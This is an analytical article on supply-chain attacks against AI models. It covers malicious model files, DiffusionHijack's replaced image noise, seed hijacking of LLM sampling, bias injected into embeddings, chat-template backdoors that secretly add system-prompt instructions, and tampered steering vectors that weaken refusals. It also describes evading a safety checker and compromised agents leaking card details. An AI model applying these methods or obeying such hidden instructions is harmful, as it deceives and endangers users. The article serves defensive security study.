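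PyTorch's weights-only setting has also failed. CVE-2025-32434, disclosed in April 2025, let a crafted model file run code even with the setting on. Pluto Security cites this flaw and concludes that developers should treat loading a model as running code, whatever the settings. The record since 2025 supports this advice, although the settings still stop attackers who have no such flaw to exploit.

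### How much malicious code researchers have found

Zhao and colleagues built a detector called MalHug and ran it for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. MalHug scanned 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets, totaling 179.4 terabytes. It extracts loading scripts from datasets and translates the instructions in pickle files and Keras Lambda layers back into readable code, without running them. It picks out code that uses functions on a list of risky ones. It then traces how data moves through that code, for example from a user's stored passwords to a network connection, and searches for known patterns such as commands that give an outsider control of the machine. Researchers reviewed the results by hand.

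Tracing the data matters because checking code only against a list of risky functions produces many false alarms. That check matched 4,639 uses, 91% of them calls to getattr, an ordinary Python function that looks up part of an object by name. The researchers found no malicious use of getattr.

MalHug identified 91 malicious models, about one in 7,800. Of these, 76 used pickle-based files and 15 used Lambda layers. It also found nine malicious scripts among the 6,578 datasets that had a loading script, about one in 730. One account had published ten models that connected the user's machine to a remote server and let whoever ran the server control the machine. A loading script in another repository stole passwords and cookies from Chrome.

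The 91 models include some harmless demonstrations by security researchers, so the number of real attacks was lower. But MalHug may have missed other attacks, and the team could not measure how many because it had no reliable collection of known malicious models. MalHug also did not examine the custom Python code that trust_remote_code is meant to control.

Siddiq and colleagues studied five model hubs and found 46,097 repositories with custom code: 36,697 on Hugging Face, 6,165 on OpenCSG, 3,193 on ModelScope, 26 on PyTorch Hub and 16 on OpenMMLab. These repositories made up only 1.74% of all models on Hugging Face, but every repository on PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab had custom code. They then traced which files could run while a model loads, and kept 67,009 of 128,487 Python files for analysis.

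They applied three tools that look for coding mistakes an attacker might exploit, and one that looks for signs of malware. The table gives the results for Hugging Face. On OpenCSG and ModelScope, each tool's most common finding was of the same kind as on Hugging Face, but the share of repositories flagged differed widely. Bandit, for example, flagged 31.9% on OpenCSG, and YARA 0.4%.

| Tool | What it looks for | Repositories flagged | Most common finding |
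|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Insecure code | 2,824 (7.7%) | "Assert" statements, a usually harmless way to test an assumption |
| Semgrep | Insecure code | 1,691 (4.6%) | Unsafe loading of saved objects, as with pickle |
| CodeQL | Insecure code | 1,894 (5.2%) | Comparisons that might reveal a secret through how long they take |
| YARA | Signs of malware | 2,562 (7.0%) | The signature of a file format for 3D graphics |

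Semgrep's findings are the most worrying because unsafe loading can let an attacker run code through an otherwise harmless model. Many of Bandit's findings matter little. Its second most common finding was a hard-coded password, but Bandit looks for these by variable name and treats "token" as suspicious, so a variable named for a language model's text tokens can trigger the warning.

YARA's matches are not evidence of malware. About 83% of them on Hugging Face were for the 3D format, and most of the other common ones were for code that appears to check whether it is running in a virtual machine. Malware does this to avoid analysis, but harmless software does it too. The paper's conclusion describes such matches as malicious code, while its results section more carefully calls them indicators. The researchers also ran four malware scanners, which found nothing in the code that runs at load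 time. Those scanners mainly inspect model files, so this result is weak evidence that the Python code is clean.

Hugging Face was the only one of the five hubs with documented automatic scanning of uploads when the researchers checked in October 2025. OpenMMLab's maintainers reviewed contributions by hand. No hub isolated custom code from the rest of the user's machine.

A low rate of malicious models can still mean many victims, because a single repository may become popular very quickly. In 2026, a malicious repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list and had roughly 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, according to Pluto Security's account of research by the security company HiddenLayer. Its program stole browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and SSH keys. Users had to start the program themselves, so it did not exploit any flaw in Diffusers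 or Transformers. Nobody has reported how many users ran it.

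## Controlling images by replacing the random noise

DiffusionHijack, the attack by You and colleagues, takes the random numbers an image starts from and replaces them with numbers the attacker controls. The denoising formula explains why this works and why the attack depends so heavily on knowing the prompt.

### How the noise determines the picture

At each step the scheduler turns the denoiser's noise estimate into slightly cleaner latents. DiffusionHijack is easiest to understand with a scheduler called DDIM, which Song, Meng and Ermon (2020) introduced in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* as a way to make pictures in fewer steps. With 50 steps, the pipeline starts from x₅₀, the latent noise, and works down to x₀, the clean latents that the decoder turns into pixels. Each step calculates xₜ₋₁ from xₜ:

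xₜ₋₁ = √(αₜ₋₁) · p + √(1 − αₜ₋₁ − σₜ²) · eₜ + σₜ · nₜ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| xₜ | The latents when t steps remain |
| αₜ | The share of clean picture in the mixture at that stage, from near 0 (almost all noise) to 1 (no noise), according to a fixed schedule |
| eₜ | The denoiser's estimate of the noise in xₜ, given the prompt |
| p | The clean picture that this estimate implies |
| nₜ | Fresh random noise, drawn for this step |
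| σₜ | The amount of fresh noise that the step adds |
| η (eta) | The stochasticity parameter, a setting from 0 to 1 that scales σₜ |

The values of p and σₜ come from two further formulas:

p = (xₜ − √(1 − αₜ) · eₜ) / √(αₜ)

σₜ = η · √((1 − αₜ₋₁) / (1 − αₜ)) · √(1 − αₜ / αₜ₋₁)

A noisy picture at stage t is √(αₜ) times the clean picture plus √(1 − αₜ) times the noise. The formula for p rearranges this relation and uses the denoiser's estimate in place of the unknown noise. The step then mixes p with noise again, using the smaller proportion of noise for the next stage. Part of that noise is the old estimate and part can be new, and η sets how much of each is used.

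When η is 0, σₜ is also 0, so the step adds no fresh noise. Suppose a single latent number is 1, αₜ is 0.25, αₜ₋₁ is 0.36 and the denoiser estimates the noise at 0.5. Then p is (1 − 0.866 × 0.5) / 0.5, or 1.134, and the next value is 0.6 × 1.134 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 1.08. The denoiser's estimate isn't random either, because a network with fixed weights returns the same output for the same latents, step number and prompt. So x₅₀ determines x₄₉, and so on down to x₀. With the weights, prompt and settings fixed, only a change in the latent noise can change the picture. Hugging Face sets η to 0 by default in its DDIM pipeline.

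When η is above 0, every step draws new random numbers, so the starting noise alone no longer determines the picture. But a pipeline that starts from the same seed gets the same x₅₀ and the same nₜ at each step, so it produces the same picture. The seed has to be reset for each picture. Hugging Face's *Reproducibility* explains that a generator's internal state changes as it supplies numbers, so a second picture from the same generator comes out different.

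The starting noise may matter more than the later draws. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024), a large study of seeds in image models, reports that switching to a different seed partway through denoising made no visible change to the picture. However, the experiment used a DDIM scheduler. If η was left at 0, there was no later noise for the new seed to change, and the experiment does not test pipelines that do add it.

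### Two ways to replace the noise

In the fixed-tensor version of DiffusionHijack, the attacker prepares a block of noise in advance, and the poisoned package replaces PyTorch's function for drawing normally distributed numbers with one that always returns this block. In the seeded-generator version, the package makes the pipeline draw its numbers from a generator that starts from the attacker's seed. You et al. designed the seeded version for pipelines with η above 0. The fixed block would also make those pipelines repeatable, but it would add identical noise at every step. The denoiser did not learn to handle such repeated noise, which would probably spoil the picture.

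The researchers tested the attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and XL with the official weights, 50 steps and a guidance scale of 7.5. In each condition they ran each of ten prompts ten times, for 100 trials in total. They used SSIM (structural similarity), which is 1 for identical images, to measure how alike the images were.

When the attacker knew the prompt, every trial on all three models scored 1.00. With the seeded generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5 also scored 1.00 when η was 0.2 or 0.5. Without the attack, pictures averaged 0.18 to 0.19 on versions 1.4 and 1.5, and 0.40 on XL, whose pictures resemble one another more in structure.

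The DDIM formula predicts a perfect score with no variation. Any user who sets a seed and runs the same prompt twice gets the same result, so the ten repetitions are not independent tests. The experiment confirms that a package can impose the repetition without the user's knowledge. It doesn't show that the attack would work on another machine, because the researchers ran everything on one workstation. Hugging Face's *Create reproducible pipelines* warns users to expect similar results on different platforms, not identical ones. A victim with another graphics card might therefore get a picture that differs slightly from the one the attacker prepared, though for most purposes the difference would not matter to the attacker.

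The attacker has to predict the number of steps, the guidance scale, the picture size and the model version as well as the prompt, because changing any of them changes the result. An application that sends one fixed prompt with fixed settings would be a much easier target than a person experimenting with different prompts and settings.

### How freely the attacker can choose the picture

You et al. describe the target as any image the attacker wants. Their experiments show that an attacker can make the pipeline repeat a picture, but they don't show how closely the output can match a picture chosen beforehand.

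One method is to generate many pictures for the expected prompt and keep the noise that produced the best one. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) uses the same procedure for a harmless purpose. A second model scores the picture produced from each candidate noise, and a search algorithm looks for noise with a higher score. You et al. report three to five seconds per picture on their graphics card, so an attacker with similar equipment could try roughly 17,000 to 29,000 candidates a day. The search can only find pictures that the genuine model would sometimes produce for that prompt. It could plausibly find an ugly or embarrassing version of the requested scene, but is much less likely to find a particular company's logo when the prompt asks for a cat.

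The attacker could instead start from a finished picture and run the DDIM steps backwards to find noise that would produce it. This process, called inversion, is only approximate. Going back from xₜ₋₁ to xₜ requires the denoiser's estimate for xₜ, but xₜ is not yet known. The usual method substitutes the estimate for xₜ₋₁, and the errors build up over the steps. Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani (2026), in *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, compared existing methods on models of faces, bedrooms and churches. The methods recreated pictures reasonably well but consistently failed to recover the noise that had produced them.

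An attacker only needs noise that produces the right picture, so it would not have to match the original noise. However, the recovered noise does not look properly random. *There and Back Again* (Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja, 2024) reports a measure of correlation between neighbouring values that averaged 0.155 on Stable Diffusion XL, compared with 0.036 for real random noise. The values also varied too little where the picture was smooth, as in a plain sky. Anyone who examined the values might notice the pattern, but changing the first inversion steps largely removed it, so it would not reliably stop an attacker. The paper also notes that strong guidance makes the approximation worse, and text-to-image pipelines normally use guidance.

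### When the attacker does not know the prompt

You et al. also fixed the noise and varied the prompt, using 100 pairs of prompts at each of three guidance scales on Stable Diffusion 1.5. For comparison, they supplied fresh noise from a quantum random number generator.

| Guidance scale | SSIM with the attacker's noise | SSIM with fresh noise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.279 | 0.066 | 0.213 |
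| 3.0 | 0.256 | 0.091 | 0.165 |
| 7.5 | 0.222 | 0.109 | 0.113 |

The attacker's noise clearly has some effect, but the effect shrinks as the guidance scale rises. It is weakest at the default of 7.5, and the score of 0.222 is also low in absolute terms. In the known-prompt tests, ordinary pictures that shared a prompt but not their noise averaged 0.179 on the same model at the same guidance scale, with a standard deviation of 0.072. The two tests compare different pairs of pictures, so the figures are not exactly comparable. Still, pictures that share the attacker's noise seem only a little more alike than pictures that share a prompt.

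These scores contradict the statement by You and colleagues that their method works by "making the user's prompt irrelevant". So does the formula, because the prompt enters the denoiser's estimate at each of the 50 steps. Even at a guidance scale of 1.0, the pipeline uses the estimate it made with the user's prompt. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers concede that similarity without the prompt is moderate and that stronger conditioning on the prompt may partly protect users.

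SSIM compares patterns of light and dark, so a low score doesn't rule out other kinds of influence. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* gives a better idea of what fixed noise controls across different prompts. The researchers generated about 46 million pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.0 and SDXL Turbo, using the same 1,024 seeds for each of 22,512 prompts. They trained a classifier to identify the seed from the picture alone, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

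Some seeds tended to produce grey pictures, white skies or dark borders whatever the prompt. For a given type of object, such as a horse or a bowl, the seed largely determined its position, size and apparent distance, even when the adjective in the prompt changed. Image quality also varied with the seed. With Stable Diffusion 2.0, the best seed had an FID of 21.60 and the worst 31.97. FID compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs, and a lower score means a closer match.

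An attacker who does not know the prompt could therefore make a service's pictures greyer, more repetitive or somewhat worse, or push the main object towards one side. That might interest a saboteur, but it gives far less control than choosing what the picture shows.

### The safety-checker result and the impossible distance

You et al. also report that DiffusionHijack gets past Stable Diffusion's safety checker. With unsafe target pictures, the checker passed 100% of the images made with the fixed tensor and 98% of those made with the seeded generator.

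Replacing the noise does not change the checker, which looks at the finished picture, but it lets the attacker choose that picture. Someone who knows the prompt can make candidates in advance, run the same public checker on each, and keep only noise whose picture passes. The victim's pipeline then repeats the calculation, and the picture passes again. You and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can select noise in this way. A success rate near 100% is therefore little evidence of how often the checker fails. To measure that, the researchers would have had to include unsafe pictures that had not been selected for passing. The attack does let an attacker exploit an occasional failure reliably, since anyone who finds a single unsafe picture that the checker fails to flag can send it to everyone who uses that prompt.

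The evidence that these pictures departed from what the user had asked for is weaker still. It consists of a "CLIP shift" of 2.6 for the fixed tensor and 2.2 for the seeded generator. CLIP is a model that represents texts and pictures as lists of numbers, which point in similar directions when a text describes a picture well. You and colleagues define the shift as the cosine distance between the prompt's list and the picture's, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine is never below −1, so the distance is never above 2, and both reported values are too high to fit this definition.

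Both averages are therefore impossible under the stated definition. The researchers may have rescaled the distance or used a different measure, but they give no other definition and no figure for ordinary pictures, so readers can't tell from these averages whether the pictures strayed far from the prompt.

Code that can replace a PyTorch function can usually replace the finished picture as well, which requires neither the prompt nor a lucky search. The advantage of replacing the noise instead is that every later stage runs normally and the model really does generate the picture. You et al. go further and call the attack inherently undetectable, a much stronger claim than their experiments support.

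### An earlier attack on randomness

*DiffusionHijack* (You and colleagues, May 2026) states that nobody had studied the security of the PRNG in image pipelines. Researchers had already studied how attackers could use random numbers elsewhere in machine learning. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023), Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson tampered with the generator in NumPy, a common Python library for numerical work, to make an image classifier appear more reliable than it was.

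Their target was randomised smoothing, a method of checking whether small changes to a picture could fool a classifier. The method adds random noise to many copies of the picture, classifies every copy and takes the most common answer. It then calculates a radius within which no change to the picture should alter that answer:

R = (d / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(a) − Φ⁻¹(b))

Here d is the standard deviation of the noise, *a* is the probability of the most common answer and *b* is the probability of the second most common. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal bell curve. If d is 0.25, *a* is 97.7% and *b* is 2.3%, the positions are about 2 and −2, and R is 0.5. The formula assumes that the noise follows a normal distribution. If an attacker skews the noise to one side, the noisy copies cover only part of the area around the picture, the answers may agree more often, and the radius comes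 out too large.

Dahiya and colleagues first replaced the normal distribution with others. Some, such as the uniform distribution, reduced the classifier's accuracy so much that a user would probably have noticed. They then altered the generator itself. NumPy makes each normally distributed number from 64 random bits, one of which determines its sign. In the strongest attack, they fixed that bit so that all the noise was positive.

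They tested the attack on 500 small photographs, with 10,000 noisy copies of each. It inflated the radius by a factor of at least 1.5 for 28% of the pictures they compared, and by a factor of 81 in the worst case. Earlier research they cite found that changes of up to 1.5 times the true radius had a 17% chance of fooling a smoothed classifier, rising to 53% at twice the radius.

Stronger versions of the attack were easier to detect, although the researchers describe the attack as very hard to detect. The version that produced the 81-fold figure failed a basic test of whether ones and zeros are equally common, on all 1,000 streams of a million bits. The two versions hardest to detect inflated the radius by at most 18 and 6 times. Standard tests missed those two in short samples and reliably detected them only in samples of more than 100,000 bits. NIST, the US standards agency that publishes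 the tests, recommends a minimum of 100 bits for the three most effective tests.

Dahiya and colleagues changed the distribution of the numbers but left them unpredictable. DiffusionHijack can instead use a stored block of noise that follows the normal distribution perfectly. The block would pass a test of its distribution, but the attacker knows every number in it.

### Seeds and generators in common software

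*One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, February 2026) surveys how machine-learning software produces random numbers. It covers 13 frameworks and libraries and finds no agreement on which generator to use or where the seed should come from.

| Software | Default generator | Default source of the seed |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Mersenne Twister on ordinary processors, Philox on graphics cards | The operating system's random source, or the clock on 32-bit Windows |
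| TensorFlow | Philox | The operating system |
| JAX | ThreeFry | The user, who must supply one |
| Keras | Whichever its underlying framework provides | A fixed piece of text, "global_seed" |
| TensorFlow's edition of Keras | TensorFlow's | A random number from 1 to a billion |
| NumPy | PCG64 | The operating system |

A fixed seed or one based on the clock lets an outsider work out the random numbers without tampering with any code. Prabhu and colleagues give the example of TensorFlow Federated, which trains a shared model on data from many participants and adds noise to hide what each contributed. TensorFlow Federated takes the seed for some of that noise from the server's clock. At microsecond precision, a participant who can narrow the server's start time to a ten-second window has about ten million possible seeds. The participant can test them all and then subtract the noise.

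Image tools have a similar weakness. Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Pirates Need a Map*, found that PyTorch uses only 32 bits of the seed when it generates noise on an ordinary processor, which leaves about 4.3 billion possibilities. To help reconstruct prompts, which some artists sell, they recovered the seeds of about 95% of the images they studied from CivitAI, a site for sharing generated images, at 140 minutes per seed. Their work also confirms how much the noise matters, because common measures of image similarity changed more with a different seed than with different style words in the prompt.

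Diffusers has the 32-bit weakness only in certain configurations. Hugging Face acknowledged the report but planned no immediate change. This is defensible because the library's users mostly want variety and repeatable results, and have no reason to keep the seed secret.

Prabhu and colleagues sort attacks on randomness by target: the source of the seed, a library that the framework depends on, or the framework itself. For each, they distinguish between exploiting an existing weakness and planting malicious code. They class the attack by Dahiya and colleagues as an attack on a library. DiffusionHijack, which came three months later, fits best among attacks on the framework, since it replaces one of PyTorch's own functions. Prabhu and colleagues expect attacks on the framework to give the attacker the most power and to be the least covert. Their survey concentrates on training, privacy and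 robustness, and does not cover the noise that a generative model starts from.

They also checked whether developers test their software's random numbers. Most frameworks test that a given seed always gives the same output, but few test whether the output follows the right distribution. JAX Privacy was the only one of the 13 to run a statistical test on the normal distribution it uses. PyTorch has such a test, but for a part of the library that no machine-learning function relies on. Better tests of this kind would catch programming errors before a release, but they would not stop a package from swapping the function later on a user's machine. A safer seed would not stop this either, because the replacement function can ignore it. Prabhu and colleagues address this problem with a separate tool called RNGGuard.

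### The same method applied to text

An attacker can exert finer control over language models, which also use random numbers. *Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, extends the method to text and credits Dahiya and colleagues with the earlier attack on randomised smoothing.

The sampling code lays the tokens' probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, draws a random number and picks the token whose stretch contains it. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6, "no" 0.3 and "maybe" 0.1, any number between 0.9 and 1 selects "maybe". An attacker who wants "maybe" can therefore replace the random number with 0.95, and can choose each later token the same way.

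The researchers tried this 540 times on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with 20 prompts and nine combinations of sampling settings. The model produced exactly the intended tokens in 538 trials. In the other two, the intended token had a probability below one in ten million, so its stretch of the line was too narrow for the computer's arithmetic to hit. The method also worked in every trial on four newer models with up to 7 billion weights. These models had all been trained further to follow instructions or to reason, which changes the token probabilities but not how a token is drawn from them.

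The researchers report that the sampling settings made no difference, but this can be true only for tokens that the settings don't exclude. Many applications discard unlikely tokens before sampling, and a discarded token has no section of the line, so no number can select it.

The text attack also requires more access than DiffusionHijack. A fixed block of image noise works without any knowledge of what the model is doing, but the text attacker's code has to read the model's probabilities before each draw. Code with that much access could write the attacker's chosen token directly into the reply. Steering the draw instead keeps the recorded probabilities consistent with the text, which would matter only if someone checked them.

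## Changing what the model is told after the user has typed

An attacker who replaces the noise has little control over the picture without knowing the victim's prompt in advance. Tampering with the prompt on its way to the model avoids this problem, because the attacker can add the same thing to whatever the user typed. Convenient places to do this are the embeddings that an image pipeline makes from the prompt, the template that wraps a chat message, and a language model's activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next). In each case, the user's own words stay the same on the screen.

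### Adding a mood to the embeddings

In *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) aimed to make pictures slightly gloomier or more cheerful without changing their subject. They had GPT-4 write 200 plain captions about people, then a second version of each with negative adjectives in front of the nouns. For example, a caption about a picnic among friends became one about a chaotic picnic among unruly friends in an untidy park.

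The text encoder turned all the captions into embeddings. In Stable Diffusion 2.1 these are 77 rows of 1,024 numbers, one row per token. The researchers subtracted the embeddings of each neutral caption from those of its negative version and averaged the differences over all N pairs:

direction = (1/N) · Σ (negativeᵢ − neutralᵢ)

Averaging the changes removes most of what is specific to one caption, such as the picnic, and keeps what the changes have in common. An attacker can add the resulting fixed block of numbers to the embeddings of any prompt.

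The full block is too much for some prompts and too little for others, so a small neural network scales it to fit:

biased = prompt + scale(prompt) ⊙ direction

The sign ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. If the direction had only two numbers, 1.5 and 0.5, and the network returned scales of 0.8 and 0.2, the module would add 1.2 and 0.1. The real network returns one scale for each token position and one for each of the 1,024 columns. The researchers trained the network on the same caption pairs to bring the scaled direction as close as possible to each pair's actual difference.

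They then made two pictures from each of 1,000 neutral captions, one with the module and one without, using the same seed for both. They used LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, to classify which picture in each pair was more negative, or whether the two were the same in tone.

| Method | More negative | More positive | Same | CLIP text-image agreement | SSIM with the original |
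|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 14.4% | 6.7% | 78.9% | 0.3633 | 1.00 |
| Rewriting the prompt itself | 89.1% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.3458 | 0.52 |
| Direction without scaling | 82.2% | 12.5% | 5.3% | 0.3596 | 0.59 |
| Direction with scaling | 80.2% | 12.8% | 7.0% | 0.3637 | 0.70 |

Scaling lowers the success rate by two percentage points but keeps the picture closer to the original. The agreement between picture and prompt stays at about 0.36, so checking that they match would not reveal a problem.

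The 14.4% comes from the "no attack" pairs. The two pictures in each pair were identical, yet LLaVA saw a difference in mood in 21% of the pairs. It did worse on Stable Diffusion XL, calling the second picture more positive in 46.9% of identical pairs. Huang and colleagues attribute this to that image model's cheerful style, but style can't explain a difference between identical pictures. LLaVA was probably rating the mood of the pictures as well as comparing them. This error is too small to explain a rise from 14.4% to 80.2%, though it makes the exact figures doubtful.

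The attack was also weaker on Stable Diffusion XL. Negative judgements rose only from 1.7% to 35.1% for pictures of people, although they reached 96.4% for animals and 92.2% for natural scenes with the same module, which was trained on captions about people.

A small test with people is more convincing. Huang and colleagues showed 24 participants 20 pairs of pictures each and asked which picture in each pair was more negative. Participants chose the altered picture 67.3% of the time and the original 8.9%, and were otherwise unsure. When asked which picture had been tampered with, they chose the altered one 35.8% of the time and the original 35.7%. They could compare both pictures, whereas a real user sees only the altered one and might need to see many before noticing a slant.

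Two existing methods for removing bias barely helped. One removes directions associated with particular biased words, but 78.2% of pictures still came out more negative. With the other method, 79.6% did, and text-image agreement fell to 0.139, so the pictures no longer matched their prompts.

Huang and colleagues assume that an insider adds the module during development, a service provider adds it to its own service, or somebody shares a modified model. A poisoned package is another way to deliver the module, since its code can add the direction between the text encoder and the denoiser. The code can also target particular users. The researchers imagine a service that sends gloomier pictures only to certain internet addresses.

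### Chat templates that add instructions

The chat template, which separates the user's words from the developer's instructions, is usually a small program in a language called Jinja2. NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF* points out that Jinja2 has loops, conditions and variables, and that the template for Google's Gemma 4 is about 250 lines long. An application has to run the template whenever a new message arrives.

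The template often comes in the same file as the weights, as it does in GGUF, a popular format for running compressed models on one's own computer. Volunteers make many GGUF files from model developers' original releases, so a user may be trusting a stranger's copy of the template.

A template is a program, so it can check the user's message and add text based on what it contains. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, altered templates to check the latest message for a particular phrase. If the phrase was there, the template added an instruction at the top of the system prompt, the part of the input reserved for the model's operator. Developers train models to give these instructions priority. Without the phrase, the altered template's output was identical to the genuine one's. The attacker needs only a place to publish the altered file, not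 access to the training or to the victim's computer.

The study, first released in February 2026, covered eighteen models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. The researchers ran each model with the genuine and the altered template, and with and without the phrase. In the first test they asked 500 factual questions, and the phrase was "please answer precisely". The hidden instruction was to give wrong but believable answers. With the altered template and the phrase together, average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8%. Either one alone changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. A hurried reader would accept the sort of wrong answers the models gave. For example, one model gave Sydney as the capital of Australia and Aldous Huxley as the author of *1984*.

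In the second test, the phrase was "include references if relevant", and the instruction was to include the attacker's web address. On average, the models included it in 90% of answers when told to make it visible, 81% when told to hide it in a comment in the page's code, and 67% when told to encode it. They never included it without the phrase. The results were similar on four programs for running models, which is unsurprising because all four run the template before the model receives any input.

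Larger models were usually easier to misdirect. Under attack, the smallest Llama model answered 19.2% of the factual questions correctly, and the largest 0.2%. Fogel and colleagues suggest that the attack exploits a model's ability to follow instructions, so models that do this better are more vulnerable, but they acknowledge they have shown only a correlation.

Qwen3-4B, a small model that can reason at length before answering, is the clearest exception, and kept an accuracy of 67.6%. The larger Qwen3-8B also did comparatively well in AgentDojo, a set of tests in which a model uses tools for tasks such as banking. It performed the attacker's task in 19.2% of triggered runs, compared with 60.9% for Mistral-8B and 68.9% for GPT-OSS-20B. Fogel and colleagues read its reasoning and found that it seldom refused the hidden instruction. In most cases, it either reasoned only about the user's task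 or ran out of space before acting. GPT-OSS-20B also reasons before it answers, so reasoning does not reliably protect a model. All eighteen models are weak by the standards of late 2026. A stronger model might detect that an instruction works against the user, or it might carry out the instruction more competently.

The researchers also tried the attack on two real agent programs. A web-browsing agent sent a test customer's card details to the researchers' server in all four triggered trials, then completed the purchase as normal. When a developer asked OpenHands, a coding agent, to make a web application "production ready", it did so but also added a link to a script on the attacker's server. The script then ran in the browser of anyone who opened the application, even though they had never downloaded the poisoned model.

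*BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) relies on the model, rather than the template, to detect the trigger. Its template adds the same instruction to every conversation, telling the model to give a chosen answer if a certain word or sentence appears. This worked in up to 100% of cases on tasks such as sorting sentences into categories. However, anyone who printed the full text sent to the model would see the instruction every time, whereas with the template by Fogel and colleagues they would see it only if they happened to use the trigger phrase.

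Wang and colleagues tested six open models and three closed ones. Customers of a closed model do not download its template, so the closed-model results mainly confirm that these models will follow such an instruction once it is in the system prompt. A tampered package that sends requests to the model could insert it there.

### What hubs and surveys have found

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned GGUF files to Hugging Face. The site's automatic scans raised no warning, and the researchers then removed the files. The scanners look for known malware and files that run code when loaded, but the poisoned templates contained only ordinary Jinja2 conditions and English text. When Wang and colleagues asked a language model to judge templates, it caught only a small fraction of the malicious ones.

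Reading the template on a model's web page may not help either. Fogel (2025), in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, reported that Hugging Face displayed the template from the first GGUF file in a repository, although the other files could contain different ones. Hugging Face replied that this was a matter of display and not a vulnerability. LM Studio, which makes a popular program for running models at home, replied that users are responsible for choosing models they can trust.

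Nobody seems to have used the method in a real attack so far. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson collected the templates from about 156,000 GGUF models listed on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found no malicious ones. He calls the risk "plausible but currently unexploited". However, he inspected only about 50 templates after merging duplicates and near-duplicates, whereas Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct ones on the site in April. Some of the difference is growth, and much of it is probably trivial variation in wording. But a poisoned template adds fewer than ten lines to a clean one, so merging near-duplicates could have hidden it. The survey makes a widespread attack unlikely but is weaker evidence against a rare one.

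Speakers at OWASP's 2026 US application security conference announced a free scanner for templates. They have also proposed adding templates and their signatures to CycloneDX, a standard format for listing software components.

### Steering vectors shared as plug-ins

Researchers can change a language model's behaviour without changing its weights by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its activations at one layer. They compute the vector in much the same way as Huang and colleagues computed their mood direction. To make a model answer in Spanish, for example, they record its activations on prompts that ask for Spanish and on the same prompts without that request, and use the average difference as the vector.

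Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) note in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* that Hugging Face already hosts ready-made steering vectors for several popular models, and that llama.cpp, a widely used program for running GGUF files, can apply one with a single option. They acknowledge that far fewer people share vectors than models.

*Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined eight libraries and formats for such plug-ins. None checked a signature or a hash. All eight let a plug-in read and change activations at any layer, and four could run code while loading it.

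In their threat model, the attacker publishes a plug-in that makes a model refuse more harmful requests, and it really does so. It also promotes a brand whenever the user asks a shopping question. The attacker does not know which model a victim will use or what they will ask, but can prepare a version for each popular model. At one layer, the plug-in replaces the activations h with

h′ = h + α · (g · brand + (1 − g) · refusal)

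*Brand* and *refusal* are steering vectors, and α sets their strength, 0.6 by default. The gate g is 1 for shopping questions and 0 for everything else. A small trained component sets g by multiplying the activations by a matrix of weights and checking whether the result's length exceeds a threshold. The trigger is the subject of the question, so no particular word has to appear.

The researchers tested six brands, from Coca-Cola to Mercedes, on five models. The table gives the average for each model.

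| Model | Answers naming the brand, without plug-in | With plug-in | Harmful requests refused, without plug-in | With plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 31% | 81% | 74% | 100% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 29% | 94% | 84% | 98% |
| Mistral-7B | 31% | 81% | 16% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 37% | 75% | 96% | 98% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 36% | 77% | 92% | 96% |

Yan and colleagues report an attack success rate of up to 97.8%, although their results include a rate of 100% for Nike on LLaMA-3.1-8B. Both figures overstate the attack's effect, because the researchers count any answer that names the brand as a success, and the unaltered models often named these brands anyway. Averaged over all brands and models, the share of answers naming the brand rose from about 33% to 82%, which is a fairer measure and still a large effect. Of the answers that named the brand, between 72% and 96% were favourable.

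The genuine safety feature attracts users and also helps hide the attack. A version with only the brand vector often weakened refusals, in one case from 74% to 28%, which a user who tested the model's safety would notice. But the formula adds the refusal vector to every question that is not about shopping, including harmless ones, so the plug-in may also refuse ordinary requests, which might expose it. Yan and colleagues measured refusals only on safety-related questions, so their results don't show whether this happens.

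The gate also limits which file formats can carry the attack. It is code that the researchers register while the plug-in loads, so a format that stores only numbers could not hold it. An attacker whose plug-in can run code during loading could also steal files, as with any malicious pickle file.

Aidakhmetov and colleagues describe an attack that needs no such code. The attacker replaces about 6% of the changeable words in a set of example texts, mostly with near-synonyms, computes an ordinary steering vector from the texts, and publishes both. The vector still has its advertised effect, such as making the model answer in Spanish, but it also points partly in the direction that suppresses refusals. Across two models and four advertised functions, 20% to 55% of harmful requests succeeded, 19 to 51 percentage points more than with an untampered vector. The likely victim is a company that installs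 the vector in a public chatbot, which then helps with requests it should refuse.

A user who recomputed the vector from the published texts would get an exact match and miss the attack, because the attack is in the texts themselves. Reading the texts would rarely reveal it. A language model asked to look for harmful or tampered texts flagged 17 of 960.

Removing the part of the vector that affects refusals works much better:

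cleaned = v − (v · r) r

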